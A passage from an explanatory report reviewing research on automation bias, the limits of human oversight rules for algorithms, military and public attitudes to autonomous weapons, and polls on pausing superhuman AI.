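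In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

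Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, who did little better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups still remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

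Whatever protected the cadets from bad AI advice did not help them accept good advice, since both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Rejecting correct information can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the information.

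Participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice, so the test could not measure how often people miss something because a machine does not flag it. The test may also understate automation bias in workplaces where the machine's answer appears first.

### Doctors with good and bad advice

Some medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

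| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Under the break-even rule, these figures help determine whether a reviewer is worth paying for. In the bank example, a review costs $3. A reviewer who caught only 20% of the errors instead of 60% would save $2 per loan, so the bank would do better without a reviewer. One who caught 46% would save $4.60, enough to justify the cost.

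Reviewing loans differs from reading mammograms, and a product on sale should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But greater accuracy might make the reviewers worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A rule requiring human approval could therefore become less effective as the machine improves, even if nobody changes the rule.

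Doctors can also fail to benefit from a machine that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If the same happened in a hospital, insisting on a doctor's judgment would make diagnoses worse.

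### Where people improved the result

Child protection workers, by contrast, used an algorithm well on the job. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an algorithm helped workers decide which reports to investigate, and hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk but did not follow the algorithm mechanically. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and the algorithm together would also do better than the algorithm alone, but they did not test full automation on real families.

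*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found that human review made AI hiring shortlists fairer to men and women. On a fairness score where higher is better, the AI's recommendations reached at most 0.699. Recruiters who reviewed them raised the score to 0.791, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the 0.813 scored by recruiters who searched without AI.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias because participants have little reason to be careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their work. Experts can still show the bias, as the radiologists did. *Same Performance,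 Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, but not their measured performance. People who knew the task better were just as susceptible.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that a rule requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them.

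Green also thinks human oversight policies make it easier to adopt bad systems. If officials don't trust an algorithm to decide alone, they can add a human and use it anyway instead of fixing it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that such a program has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that it needs to be accurate and fair if it does.

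The human then takes the blame. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives made a mistake, but the chief and the companies that supplied the system had decided that detectives would use it.

Green would put the burden of proof on an agency that wants to use an algorithm, rather than remove the human and leave the algorithm in charge. The agency would have to explain in writing why it needs the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the system. European aviation regulators put a similar burden on manufacturers that wanted to do without the second pilot.

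### Training, time and the right to refuse

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green describes bad oversight, which organisations could improve. The cadets' results and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, give some support to training. In the simulation, more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though the study had only 20 trainee radiologists and used written cases. Green cites older research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. These findings are compatible, since training could reduce the bias without removing it.

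More time might help if it makes checking easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. But the physicians with a language model gained little from it, even though they spent almost nine minutes on each case. The order of work may matter as much as the time. Green accepts that people can do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion.

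The power to overrule an algorithm is useful only if people use it well. Green reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and kept them in jail. The judges were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Yet he cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who successfully overrode many of an algorithm's errors, which fits Grimon and Mills's results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Organisational design seems to explain the difference between the judges and the child welfare staff better than any general fact about human judgment.

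Policymakers often suggest that machines should explain their advice. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more. But *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions.

None of these replies fully answers Green's objection that organisations buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. A reviewer can still add something if they have information the algorithm lacks, for example that a family has just moved in with a violent relative, but much less if they see only the algorithm's data and output.

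### What officers and the public think of autonomous weapons

Military officers seem to want some human control over AI, but not the maximum. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko asked them to consider a large war between the United States and an equally strong enemy, in which the army adopts a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions of this scenario, with randomly chosen details about the technology and its results.

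On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.59 when it was fully autonomous and 0.68 when humans and machines shared control. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control. Civilian deaths affected trust more than autonomy did, since trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision".

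Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI that advises on strategy, but the scenario describes a technology used on a battlefield. Randomizing the scenario's details also produced some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Trust is also different from support for a rule, and Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve weapons they do not trust.

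The public draws a similar line. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. The survey covered six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force without human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Most other uses met no general opposition. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they feared what rivals would do with it.

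Opposition to autonomous weapons may weaken if the weapons improve. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. People may be more attached to human judgment in medicine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March whose reading of a medical scan they would rely on if AI were proven more accurate than humans. Eighty-one percent wanted both an AI and a human, 14% only a human and 3% only the AI. The question was about respondents' own care, not what the law should require, and they did not have to pay for the second reading.

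### Polls on stopping more capable AI

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from the previous autumn. Gallup asked Americans about the trade-off between safety rules and speed. The questions below are paraphrases.

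| Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it? | 82% agree |
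| AI Policy Institute | Should the most powerful AI have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree |
| Future of Life Institute | Should nobody develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe? | 64% agree |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | Rules 80%, speed 9% |

Voters preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 45 points, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 46. Most evidently wanted some kind of limit, and a halt was many people's second choice. Campaigners can find a majority for a halt by leaving out the option people like better. For example, Common Dreams reported in the week after the Sanders–Casar bill that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with its pause and its ban on superintelligence.

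The standards in the first question included measures to stop AI from escaping human control, but also measures to stop it from helping anyone make biological weapons. The second kind limits capability, not autonomy, so the 66% can't be counted as support for autonomy caps over capability halts.

The fairest comparison is between the off switch and the rule against building uncontrolled AI that is smarter than humans, because the same people answered both questions in the same format. Support was 86% for the off switch and 82% for the rule, a small gap. Neither question mentioned drawbacks, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys, which probably raised both figures. An off switch is a weak cap, since it lets someone stop a machine but doesn't require anyone to approve what it does. None of these polls asked people to choose between reserving decisions for humans and stopping the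 development of more capable AI.
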